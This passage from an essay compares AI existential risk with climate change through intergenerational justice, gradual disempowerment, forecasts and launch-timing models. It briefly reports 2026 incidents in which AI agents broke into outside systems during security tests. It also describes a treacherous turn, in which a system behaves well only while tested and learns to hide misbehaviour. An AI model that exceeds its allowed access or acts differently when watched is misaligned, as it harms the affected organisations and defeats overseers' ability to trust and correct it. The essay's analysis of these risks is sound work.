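Kasirzadeh argues that concentrating on decisive events overlooks a second route to catastrophe. Smaller harms, which people usually discuss as ethical or social problems with AI, could build up until they passed a critical threshold. Grey and Segerie list several harms that could build up this way: AI-generated material could make it hard to tell truth from fiction, a few organisations could gain control of the most powerful systems, automation could put many people out of work, and people could lose the ability to do tasks they had handed over to machines. These harms could arise without any one system behaving badly.

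The harms of AI could reinforce one another. A public that cannot agree on basic facts may struggle to resist a company that is gaining too much power. That company may then block help for the workers it replaces, who will have less money and influence to oppose it.

The idea that humanity could fail slowly predates the present concern about AI. In the Intergenerational Justice Review, Augustine Akah writes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished "bangs", which are relatively sudden disasters, from "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything that people value.

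Ord and Kasirzadeh may disagree partly over wording. Even a slow decline could have a last moment when recovery was possible, which one could call the decisive event. But people might pass that moment without knowing it, just as they might not notice when an ice sheet can no longer recover. People who contributed to the decline early could also enjoy AI's benefits and die before the combined damage became severe.

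Kulveit and colleagues developed a more specific version in 2025, called gradual disempowerment. They observe that large institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create and spread its ideas. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

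People would still be able to vote and choose what to buy, but these powers could become less effective. Losses in one area could spread to others. A company that no longer needs many workers could use its wealth to influence politics, and the resulting laws could help it replace even more of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could be permanent, even if no AI system suddenly seized power.

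The gradual loss of human influence to AI resembles climate change in that the benefits come early and the harms come later. A firm that automates saves money immediately, and a government that uses AI may provide better services in its first year. Human influence declines more slowly, so later people could inherit institutions that no longer depended on them. The harm to them would be backloaded, meaning that it would result mainly from earlier decisions. They might no longer have the power to reverse those decisions.

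The pace of gradual disempowerment is much harder to predict than the persistence of carbon dioxide, which depends on physical and chemical processes. Disempowerment would proceed as fast as AI improved and institutions adopted it. If that took a century, much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the early decisions. If it took twenty years, many of those who welcomed the change would lose their own influence. "Gradual" here means slow compared with a sudden takeover, and the process could still fit within a lifetime.

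### Bad values or rule that last

AI could also make a bad arrangement last. Grey and Segerie use the term value lock-in for the risk that AI freezes present moral and political views before people have had time to improve them. They also consider a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Dictatorships have so far depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and on leaders who eventually died. A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems would have less to fear from refusal, and could instruct those systems to enforce the same rules after his death.

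The timing here resembles that of carbon dioxide emissions, since a brief act could have very long-lasting effects. How much of the harm is deferred depends on who accepts the arrangement at the start. A dictator who imposes it by force harms his living opponents at once, but when a society willingly makes its own values permanent, the founders may notice no harm. A slave-owning society that had done this in 1700 would have kept slavery for all later generations, and many of its free people would have approved.

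Gradual disempowerment and lasting entrenchment are thus the AI risks that most closely follow the pattern of climate change. Entrenchment fits especially well when it benefits the people who establish it, because they keep the advantages and deprive their successors of the power to change course.

### Objections to the gradual scenarios

None of these gradual catastrophes has happened, and the arguments for expecting them rely on several steps that might fail. Slow harm usually gives people time to respond. Industrial societies introduced factory laws and pollution controls after the damage became obvious, and they could restrict AI in the same way. The reply is that disempowerment would gradually weaken people's ability to correct it. A strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer who can run the business without workers. Late correction might still work, but this risk gives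 people a reason to act while they still have influence.

Good AI advice might also prevent gradual disempowerment. If everyone had a faithful AI adviser, people could foresee a loss of influence and vote against the policies that would cause it. But faithful advice to each person or company might not produce a good result for all of them. Advisers could correctly tell every competing company that it must automate because its competitors will, leaving the companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Advisers that understood the dilemma could still help people negotiate a way out. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires people to keep failing to cooperate, which is possible but not inevitable.

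People who lost their jobs might keep some economic power through their savings, pensions or shares. That would protect many people in rich countries, but not those who own little. Owners would also depend on courts and governments to keep respecting their property after the state no longer needed their taxes or labour.

AI's harms may also not be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Unemployment, propaganda and concentrated power are serious, but societies have recovered from all of them. Climate researchers and philosophers have a very similar dispute about warming. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, reports Ord's view that it is difficult to see how even 13°C of warming could directly threaten human survival, since people could still live and grow crops in some regions. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly expects rich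 countries to be able to adapt to 7–10°C.

McLaughlin replies that climate change is much more likely to cause a catastrophe indirectly. It could make war between major states more likely, spread disease or put so many social systems under strain that they collapse together. Catastrophe might then come at lower temperatures than Ord and MacAskill consider. He also notes that researchers have done relatively little work on extreme warming, so it is unwise to offer confident reassurance. He does not claim that climate change is likely to cause human extinction.

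The same reasoning supports the accumulative account of AI risk. Its weakness in both cases is that a long chain of social effects is hard to rule out but also hard to assign a probability. Anyone who counts indirect routes to catastrophe for AI should count them for climate change too. Comparing only the direct effects of warming with every possible consequence of AI would exaggerate the difference between the two.

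### Whether AI gives earlier warning

Many AI failures become visible quickly. Grey and Segerie mention a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on computers, had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, the attacked organisation reported the intrusion within days, and the developer soon traced it to its own agents. In another, the developer disclosed breaches that had begun a few months earlier. Developers could respond while the systems involved were still in use, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

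The clearest evidence of climate change comes after people have emitted large amounts of carbon dioxide. AI developers, by contrast, may discover a fault in a system while they can still withdraw it. Incidents like those of 2026 can also persuade people that AI agents can exceed the limits their developers set, even if those people would dismiss a purely theoretical argument.

But people can learn less about future harm from an AI incident than from a heatwave. Greenhouse gases contribute to heatwaves now and will contribute to worse ones as they accumulate, and scientists understand the physics well enough to project the increase. A more capable AI system may fail in a way its predecessors never did, in which case fixing the earlier fault would offer little protection.

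A system capable of a treacherous turn would make the evidence still less reliable. If it could recognise a test, it might behave well only until the test was over, so a clean record would not show that it was safe. Punishing the misbehaviour that developers notice could teach a system to hide it better. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because people can study only the failures they survive. A long series of minor accidents may show that safeguards work against minor accidents but reveal little about the kind of accident that would defeat them.

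Gradual harms may never produce a distinct incident like a security breach, which has a date, a victim and usually a technical cause. No such event has to occur for voters to become less able to influence their government, or for officials to become unable to do their work without AI. People would need to track these changes over many years, as climate scientists track temperature, and agree beforehand on how much loss of influence is too much.

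The table rates the typical form of each harm. The entries for AI are much less certain than those for climate change, and they describe what would happen if the scenario came true.

| Harm | Lag | Backloading | Deferral | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwaves and other climate extremes | Years to centuries | Strong | Substantial, though many of the living suffer too | High, because warming persists for centuries |
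| Loss of ice sheets | Centuries or longer | Strong | Very strong | Complete beyond a threshold |
| Sudden AI catastrophe | Short once the system acts | Weak | Weak if the decision-makers are still alive | Complete |
| Accumulating damage from AI | Years to decades | Increases over time | Partial | Uncertain, but possibly complete beyond a threshold |
| Gradual disempowerment | Probably decades, but depends on the pace of AI | Increases over time | Partial, or strong if the process is slow | Possibly complete once people lose their influence |
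| Lasting entrenchment of bad values or rule | Short for opponents, long for later generations | Strong for later generations | Strong if the founders benefit | Complete if nobody can ever remove it |

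## Whether short timelines make AI risk a problem for the living

If AI causes a catastrophe within a few decades, many of the people who took the risk will be among its victims. That would give the present generation a selfish reason for caution, which Gardiner thinks it largely lacks in the case of climate change. The argument has four steps:

1. Transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within decades.
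2. Any catastrophe it caused would follow soon afterwards.
3. Most people now alive would still be alive at that point.
4. Their own interests are therefore enough to justify strong precaution.

People may draw any of three conclusions from this argument:

- The first victims of an AI catastrophe are already alive.
- The interests of the living justify strong precaution, whatever anyone owes to later generations.
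- Most of what a catastrophe destroyed would be a loss to the living.

How much precaution a person has reason to want depends on more than whether they could be a victim. Drivers know that people die on the roads, but most drive anyway because they value the journey more than they fear the risk. The living have reason to want strong precaution only if the danger is also large compared with what they would give up to reduce it.

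But as with pollution, the living have a selfish reason to stop once their own share of the harm exceeds their benefit, even if later people bear most of the loss.

Whether the living would bear most of the loss depends on whether people who are never born can lose anything. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, more people will be born in the next 65 years than are alive today. If extinction deprives those people of something, their combined loss soon exceeds that of the living, whose share becomes tiny over thousands of years. Some philosophers argue that nobody can lose a life they never had. On that view, nearly all the loss from extinction falls on people alive when it happens. This argument does not apply to a permanent dictatorship, because the later people who suffered under it would exist.

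### What the forecasts predict

The idea that dangerous AI could arrive within a lifetime was already common in 2023, when more than 100 AI professors signed a statement calling for extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wrote that many signatories feared uncontrollable systems "within this decade or the next ones", and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, expected AI to broadly surpass people in abilities such as planning and persuasion within 5 to 20 years, that is, between 2028 and 2043.

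More recent forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. On the website Metaculus, volunteers predict when an AI system will pass fixed sets of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined by performance at work. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

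| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a modest set of tests ("weakly general AI") | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, some of them physical | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
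| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

The institute's dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. A 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 under that condition implies roughly a 40 per cent chance overall. However, the institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

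The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds much like being able to do every task. The middle estimate for occupations was 2116, almost seventy years later than the one for tasks. Either the researchers saw a large practical difference between tasks and occupations, or they did not have settled views on either question.

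The AI Futures Project, a group known for short timelines, relies more on measured trends. In its April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI can complete, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would soon be able to complete projects that take people months. But such trends come mostly from software tasks with clear measures of success, and they do not show how soon AI could do work without such measures.

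These forecasts support the claim that transformative AI *may* arrive within decades. Even those that predict later arrival give it a substantial chance of arriving before 2050, and people can have reason to prepare for something that is less likely than not.

But none of them predicts a catastrophe. A sudden catastrophe might come soon after AI reached the necessary level, but gradual disempowerment could take much longer. If powerful AI arrived in 2032 and people lost their influence over the next fifty years, the process would end in 2082, when fewer than half the people alive today would still be living. The second step of the argument therefore holds better for a sudden catastrophe than for a slow one.

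### How many of the living would still be alive

The United Nations' population projections allow a rough estimate of how many people alive in 2026 will still be alive at each date. The world has about 8.3 billion people in 2026, and the UN expects annual deaths to rise from just over 60 million now to about 90 million by mid-century. The estimate subtracts these deaths from the 2026 population, leaving out deaths among children born after 2026. The last two columns multiply the result by a 1 or 10 per cent chance of extinction in the year shown.

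| Year | People alive in 2026 who survive | Share | Expected deaths at 1% | Expected deaths at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8.05 billion | 97% | 80 million | 800 million |
| 2042 | 7.2 billion | 87% | 72 million | 720 million |
| 2050 | 6.55 billion | 79% | 66 million | 660 million |

Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes. If the chance of extinction in 2042 is 1 per cent, probably nobody will die of it, but everyone might. The average is still useful for comparison. The 72 million expected deaths exceed the number of people who now die each year from all causes. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, the figure would still be about 7 million.

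Moving the assumed extinction date from 2030 to 2050 reduces the expected deaths among people alive today by less than a fifth, whereas lowering the probability of extinction from 10 to 1 per cent reduces them by nine-tenths. Disagreement about whether AI will arrive in 2032 or 2050 therefore matters less for this purpose than disagreement about how dangerous it is.

The longer the period over which a risk is spread, the fewer people alive today it would be expected to kill. The best-known estimate is Toby Ord's 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI over the next hundred years. Kattan (2022), in *Extinction risks and resilience*, lists it alongside Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 6 for all existential risks together. If Ord's figure for AI referred only to extinction, and the risk were spread evenly over the century, the expected number of deaths among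 people alive today would be about 400 million, because about half of them would, on average, have died before the catastrophe struck. If the same 10 per cent risk were concentrated in 2030, the number would be twice as high.

Ord's figure also includes outcomes that people could survive, so expected deaths should be lower still. Kattan warns that such estimates are not based on reliable statistical analysis, though he thinks numbers are easier to criticise than phrases like "very unlikely". The estimates in the table have the same weakness in their probability of extinction, though their demographic part is fairly solid.

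A later date also means that more of the victims have yet to be born. The UN projects a population of about 9.7 billion in 2050, of whom about a third will have been born after 2026. A sudden catastrophe in 2050 would still kill mostly people who are alive today. By about 2075, only half of today's population would still be alive, and they would be a minority of the victims.

### Precaution without the far future

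Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they ignore the far future. They propose judging this spending by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for measures such as road safety. They prefer this to an argument from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority. According to that argument, if trillions of future lives are at stake, even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction seems to justify enormous sacrifices now. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could demand such extreme sacrifices from its present citizens.

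Suppose a programme would lower the chance of everyone in the United States dying in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. The country has about 340 million people, so the programme would prevent about 340,000 expected deaths. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the benefit would be $3.4 trillion, without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. A programme that achieved a hundredth of that reduction would still be worth $34 billion.

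Scott Alexander made the point more simply in a 2022 essay on longtermism and existential risk. Someone who believes AI might kill them and everyone they know within a few decades does not need a theory about people in the distant future to want to prevent it. He thought campaigners who began with the far future made their case harder to accept than necessary.

The calculation depends mainly on whether spending would reduce the risk. Engineers know roughly how many lives a crash barrier saves because they have records of crashes with and without one, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. A research programme might lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, do nothing, or raise it by helping developers build more powerful systems. Analysts need to put probabilities on these possibilities before they can compare them in a cost-benefit analysis.

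Scale is also a difficulty, because economists derive the value of preventing a death from small trade-offs, such as the extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. A person who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The $3.4 trillion in the example is about a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year, and spending that much would leave less for hospitals and other things that save lives. This objection weakens the case for spending the full amount, but spending far more than governments do now could still be justified.

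The interests of the living also limit precaution, since people alive today may accept some risk to get AI's benefits sooner. Shulman and Thornley admit that their approach recommends less precaution than longtermism would. They think the difference is small in practice, because the measures a government could justify to its citizens would remove almost as much existential risk as a strongly longtermist policy. That seems more plausible for extinction than for value lock-in. The founders of a lasting order may notice no harm, so a cost-benefit analysis based on their preferences could give no reason to stop them.

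### Gardiner on abrupt climate change

A similar argument has already come up in climate ethics. Scientists have warned that warming could trigger abrupt changes, such as a shift in ocean currents, within decades. If people believed such a disaster was near, they might stop treating climate change as somebody else's problem. In a 2009 paper, *Saved by Disaster?*, Gardiner considered whether this prospect would overcome the economic, psychological and intergenerational causes of inaction.

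Gardiner rejects this hope, for reasons that depend on whether present action could still prevent the abrupt change. In the case he calls Open Window, where it could, the living have some selfish reason to cut emissions, but only if enough of the harm from those emissions would arrive within the period they care about. They would still ignore any later harm, and might keep emitting even though a near-term disaster would make their own share of the damage much larger.

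In the case he calls On the Cards, earlier emissions have made the change unavoidable. The living have a strong reason to adapt, but adaptation can conflict with the interests of later people. Money for flood defences may come from the budget for cutting emissions. Some protective measures, such as running more air conditioning on coal power, directly increase emissions.

Gardiner fears that this could begin an intergenerational arms race. He writes in his 2013 reply to critics that the prospect of increasingly severe climate change might make matters much worse instead of driving solutions. A near danger would then set off the escalation already described, in which each generation protects itself at the next one's expense.

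Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023) are more hopeful about self-interest. They argue in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* that cutting emissions can no longer reasonably be described as a sacrifice by the living for the future. They define societal collapse as a widespread, hard-to-reverse loss of a society's capacity to provide things such as food, housing and security. They think warming of about 4°C makes global collapse a serious possibility this century, and that some local societies could collapse at much lower temperatures. They also cite research that found that cutting emissions brings a noticeable benefit within two decades.

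The climate projections that Steel and colleagues reproduce suggest that this benefit would be small at first. The best estimates of warming under the lowest and highest emissions scenarios differ by 0.1°C for 2021–2040, 0.8°C for 2041–2060 and 3.0°C for 2081–2100. A person aged 60 in 2026 would see little of the benefit, while a newborn might see most of it. They also rely on scenarios in which emissions keep rising for most of the century. Those scenarios lead to much more warming than the roughly 2.7°C expected under current policies, although Gardiner points to a United Nations estimate that current policies carry a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 3.3°C.

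Stanczyk (2023), in *On the Moral Challenge of the Climate Crisis*, a conference draft, takes the opposite view from Steel and colleagues. He thinks the worst effects of climate change, including the loss of the world's coastal cities, will take many centuries, so even very vulnerable countries may lack a narrow economic interest in acting fast enough to prevent them. Both sides can be right about part of the harm. The living have a selfish reason to avoid the collapse that Steel and colleagues fear, but perhaps not the slower losses that concern Stanczyk.

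### Whether the same reasoning applies to AI

Self-interest is a better motive for preventing sudden extinction from AI than for preventing abrupt climate change. A country can protect its living citizens from some warming and leave the rest to their descendants, but anyone who prevented extinction in 2042, even for selfish reasons, would also protect all later generations. Gardiner's complaint about Open Window, that the living count only the harm within their own lifetimes, is therefore weaker here.

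Even if AI threatens people alive today, part of the intergenerational problem remains, because the living can protect themselves by postponing the danger until after they die. Suppose one safety method would keep AI systems under control for the next eighty years and then fail, while another would work indefinitely but cost twice as much. A selfish generation would choose the cheaper method, leaving its successors with more powerful systems and the same problem of controlling them.

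Belief that dangerous AI is inevitable could produce something like On the Cards. A government that expected a rival to build such a system might decide it needed its own for protection. It might hand more of its military and computer security to AI because people could no longer respond fast enough. The next government would then face stronger AI systems abroad and depend more heavily on AI at home, which would give it more reason to continue. The whole sequence could take place within a decade, among the same people, so these successors need not be a new generation in the ordinary sense.

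But defending oneself against AI need not make it more dangerous for others. Burning extra coal to keep cool always adds carbon dioxide to the air, whereas repairing a flaw in widely used software also protects later users. An arms race across generations would require defences that endanger later generations, such as AI-controlled weapons or institutions that can no longer work without AI. Governments can still choose defences that avoid this, an option that Gardiner's threatened generations may lack.

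### Differences between young and old

The living include newborns and people in their nineties, who have very different amounts to lose. The table shows how many years of life people of different ages would lose in a sudden extinction, assuming for simplicity that everyone would otherwise live to 80.

| Age in 2026 | Extinction in 2030 | Extinction in 2042 | Extinction in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
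| 10 | 66 years | 54 years | 46 years |
| 40 | 36 years | 24 years | 16 years |
| 60 | 16 years | 4 years | None |

With a 10 per cent chance of extinction in 2042, the ten-year-old loses an expected 5.4 years of life and the sixty-year-old about five months. If extinction came in 2050 instead, a sixty-year-old who expected to die at 80 would have no personal stake in preventing it. Short timelines therefore bring the interests of old and young closer together, though the young always have more to lose.

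A sudden AI catastrophe would strike everyone alive at the same moment, whereas older people escape much of the harm from heatwaves because it grows slowly over the century. Rich people can move away from the worst heat and flooding, but their wealth would not protect them from an AI system that killed everyone. They might, however, benefit from a gradual concentration of power that harmed younger and poorer people.

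Older people have a stake in preventing an AI catastrophe even if they will die before it happens. Steel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that most people's well-being depends partly on believing that others will carry on after them. A scientist may find less point in her research if she expects nobody to use it, and a grandmother may find it hard to enjoy her retirement if she thinks her grandchildren will not reach theirs. But the effect depends on what people believe, so someone who dismisses the risk will feel no loss.

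People may still have a duty to act when self-interest is too weak to motivate them. Stanczyk argues that adults who hold power owe duties of intergenerational justice first to younger people who are already alive and will one day replace them. The adults must accept restrictions now if refusing them would force the young to make more serious sacrifices later. On this view, injustice between generations consists largely of delaying tasks until they become harder.

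By his figures, at the start of 2023 the world could emit a further 950 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2°C. That was less than 24 years of emissions at the current rate. If emissions had begun to fall in a straight line that year, they could have taken about 47 years to reach zero. If they continued at the current rate for ten more years first, they would then have to reach zero in about 27 years. The people making these faster cuts would include many who were children when their elders chose to wait.

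This approach avoids some of the difficulty of duties to people who do not yet exist, because living people owe each duty to other living people. It can still protect distant generations. Today's children will owe the same duty to the children of their own time, and leaving them an unmanageable problem also makes it harder for them to fulfil that duty. Gauthier's chain of cooperation between overlapping generations holds only while each generation has something to gain from the next, but Stanczyk's account does not depend on such gains because it rests on obligation.

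His account closely fits some AI risks. If officials let government departments come to depend on AI systems that nobody can properly oversee, younger people may later have to choose between accepting those systems and shutting down services they rely on. Limits that would be a nuisance in 2026 could be very painful in 2046. A sudden catastrophe is different, because the young would have no later chance to make the sacrifice their elders avoided. The wrong in that case would be exposing children to a deadly risk they could not vote on or agree to.

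## Why the living and later generations may disagree about AI risk

The living have a selfish reason to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they may also have a selfish reason to risk one. Advanced AI might cure diseases, slow ageing and make people much richer, and anyone who dies before it arrives will miss those benefits. People born a century from now could enjoy them whether AI arrived in 2040 or 2100, but an early catastrophe could prevent those people from ever existing. The living and later generations can therefore disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

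### An illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the living have an average of 40 years left without AI. If they build it now and it works, they will have 80. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *p*, building AI now gives them an average of 80(1 − *p*) years, which is more than 40 if *p* is below 50 per cent.

Suppose ten later generations follow, each as large as the present one. Their members will live for 160 years if AI succeeds, whether the living build it or leave it to the next generation. Suppose also that waiting removes the risk completely, but the living lose their extra 40 years because they will die before AI is built. The table shows years of life per head, added up across the generations.

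| Choice | The living | Ten later generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, and it works | 80 | 1,600 | 1,680 |
| Build now, and it fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one generation | 40 | 1,600 | 1,640 |

Building now gives the higher total only if 1,680(1 − *p*) is more than 1,640, which requires a risk below about 2.4 per cent. Between 2.4 and 50 per cent, building now benefits the living but lowers the total. At a risk of 10 per cent, for example, the living can expect 72 years instead of 40, a gain of 32. Each of the ten later generations loses an average of 16 years per head, or 160 across all ten.

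Even 2.4 per cent is a compromise, because later people gain nothing here from building AI early, so on their interests alone no added risk would be acceptable. The living share the danger, but only 80 of the 1,680 years at stake are theirs, so they bear just under 5 per cent of the loss (*s* in the pollution example).

If waiting only halves the risk, the threshold for the total rises to about 4.5 per cent. In general, if waiting removes a fraction *f* of the risk, the threshold is 40/(80 + 1,600*f*). When *f* is zero, the threshold is 50 per cent, the same as for the living alone, because the delay doesn't make anyone safer.

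These results assume risk neutrality, meaning that people care only about the average number of years they can expect to live. If the value of a life instead rises with the square root of its remaining length, so that 80 years are worth only 1.41 times as much as 40, the threshold for the living falls from 50 to 29 per cent. The threshold for the total falls much less, from 2.4 to 1.9 per cent.

The total also gives future lives the same weight as present ones. Changing that weight doesn't affect what the living should want for themselves, but it changes the total a lot. The threshold rises to 4.5 per cent if future lives count half as much as present ones, 17 per cent if they count a tenth as much, and 50 per cent if they count for nothing, as they would on the view that nobody can lose a life they never had.

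Finally, the disagreement in the example depends on the assumption that waiting only postpones AI. If the choice is now or never, and later generations would live for 80 years without AI, then never building it gives a total of 840 years. That is half of 1,680, so the threshold for the total is 50 per cent and the disagreement disappears.

### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) works out in much more detail what people now alive should want for themselves. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

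He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that successful AI would reduce their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate they would live for about 1,400 more years. Building AI immediately increases life expectancy if 1,400(1 − *p*) is more than 40, so any risk below 97 per cent passes the test. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. The general condition is

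p < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The 97 per cent figure marks only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and it leaves out the possibility of waiting for AI to become safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk start at p₀ and fall at a steady rate r. Launching after t years gives an average of

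E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years of life. The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the years that follow. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay if this is negative. Put another way, the living should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With 40 years left, m₀ is 2.5 per cent. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they should launch when the risk reaches about 19 per cent.

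The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best delays for a wide range of cases, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

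Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very fast, a short delay gives people most of the safety they can get. If it hardly falls, people spend more of their lives waiting and gain little safety.

Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the system they are about to release. He sums up the resulting strategy, reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before release, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for another year, and more slowly after that. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best pause before release is less than four months. If the living could also speed up the earlier stage, they should launch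 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

The constant death rate exaggerates what the living lose by waiting. At 2.5 per cent a year, a third of the people alive today would be dead by 2042. On the population estimates in the previous section, only 13 per cent would be, because most people are still far from old age. Those estimates imply a yearly death rate among people now alive of about 0.8 per cent, rising to about 0.9 per cent in the 2030s. Using the 2030s rate in Bostrom's formula lowers the risk at which the living should launch from 19 to about 7.5 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to roughly nine years.

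Later generations would still want a longer wait, though not an endless one, since some other disaster could end humanity in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs that background risk against the risk from AI. He was surprised how easily AI risks of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and he adds that selfish actors should accept even higher risks.

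As a rough calculation, suppose other disasters have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and successful AI would remove that danger. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait until the risk from AI had fallen to about 0.9 per cent. If that risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait would be 29 years, compared with nine for the living. Both waiting times assume that safety work keeps succeeding at the same rate, which is harder to believe over 29 years than over nine.

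### Jones on growth and extinction

Bostrom's result comes mainly from longer lives. The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for greater wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. People should continue as long as

g/δ > v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10 and they should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5 and they should stop at once.

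Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so even in the first case they should eventually stop. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they are. When γ is higher than 1, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit.

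| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones then considers a single decision. Society can adopt AI and accept a one-off risk of extinction, or continue without it, with growth of 2 per cent and a yearly death rate of 1 per cent. When γ is 2, his measure of welfare is proportional to

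7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the death rate. This gives 325 without AI. Raising growth to 10 per cent brings it to 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 per cent. Even infinite consumption, with no change in mortality, would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, growth only | Highest acceptable risk, death rate also halved |
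|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life matters so much because it directly offsets the danger. A second century of life might be worth nearly as much as the first, while more wealth adds little for someone already rich. The small benefit of extra wealth also explains why Jones reaches more cautious results than Bostrom when AI brings only growth. Jones's model implies that the living would differ among themselves too, since poor people gain more from extra consumption and would accept larger gambles for it than rich people.

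Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people who are not yet born. Giving them more weight lowers the acceptable risk when AI brings only wealth, from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with infinite consumption and γ of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. This is because Jones assumes the choice is now or never, so if AI were rejected, every later generation would go without the longer lives it could have given them.

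Jones accepts that it may be better to delay AI until the risk can fall no further, and to apply his calculations only then. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's model to allow for pauses. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that a pause is optimal in certain cases.

Jones also notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each living person has the same chance of dying in both cases. The cases differ for later generations, because if 10 per cent of the population died, the other 90 per cent could still have descendants. Many people think extinction is worse for this reason, and Jones says their view could justify more caution than his figures do.

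### Barnett on delay

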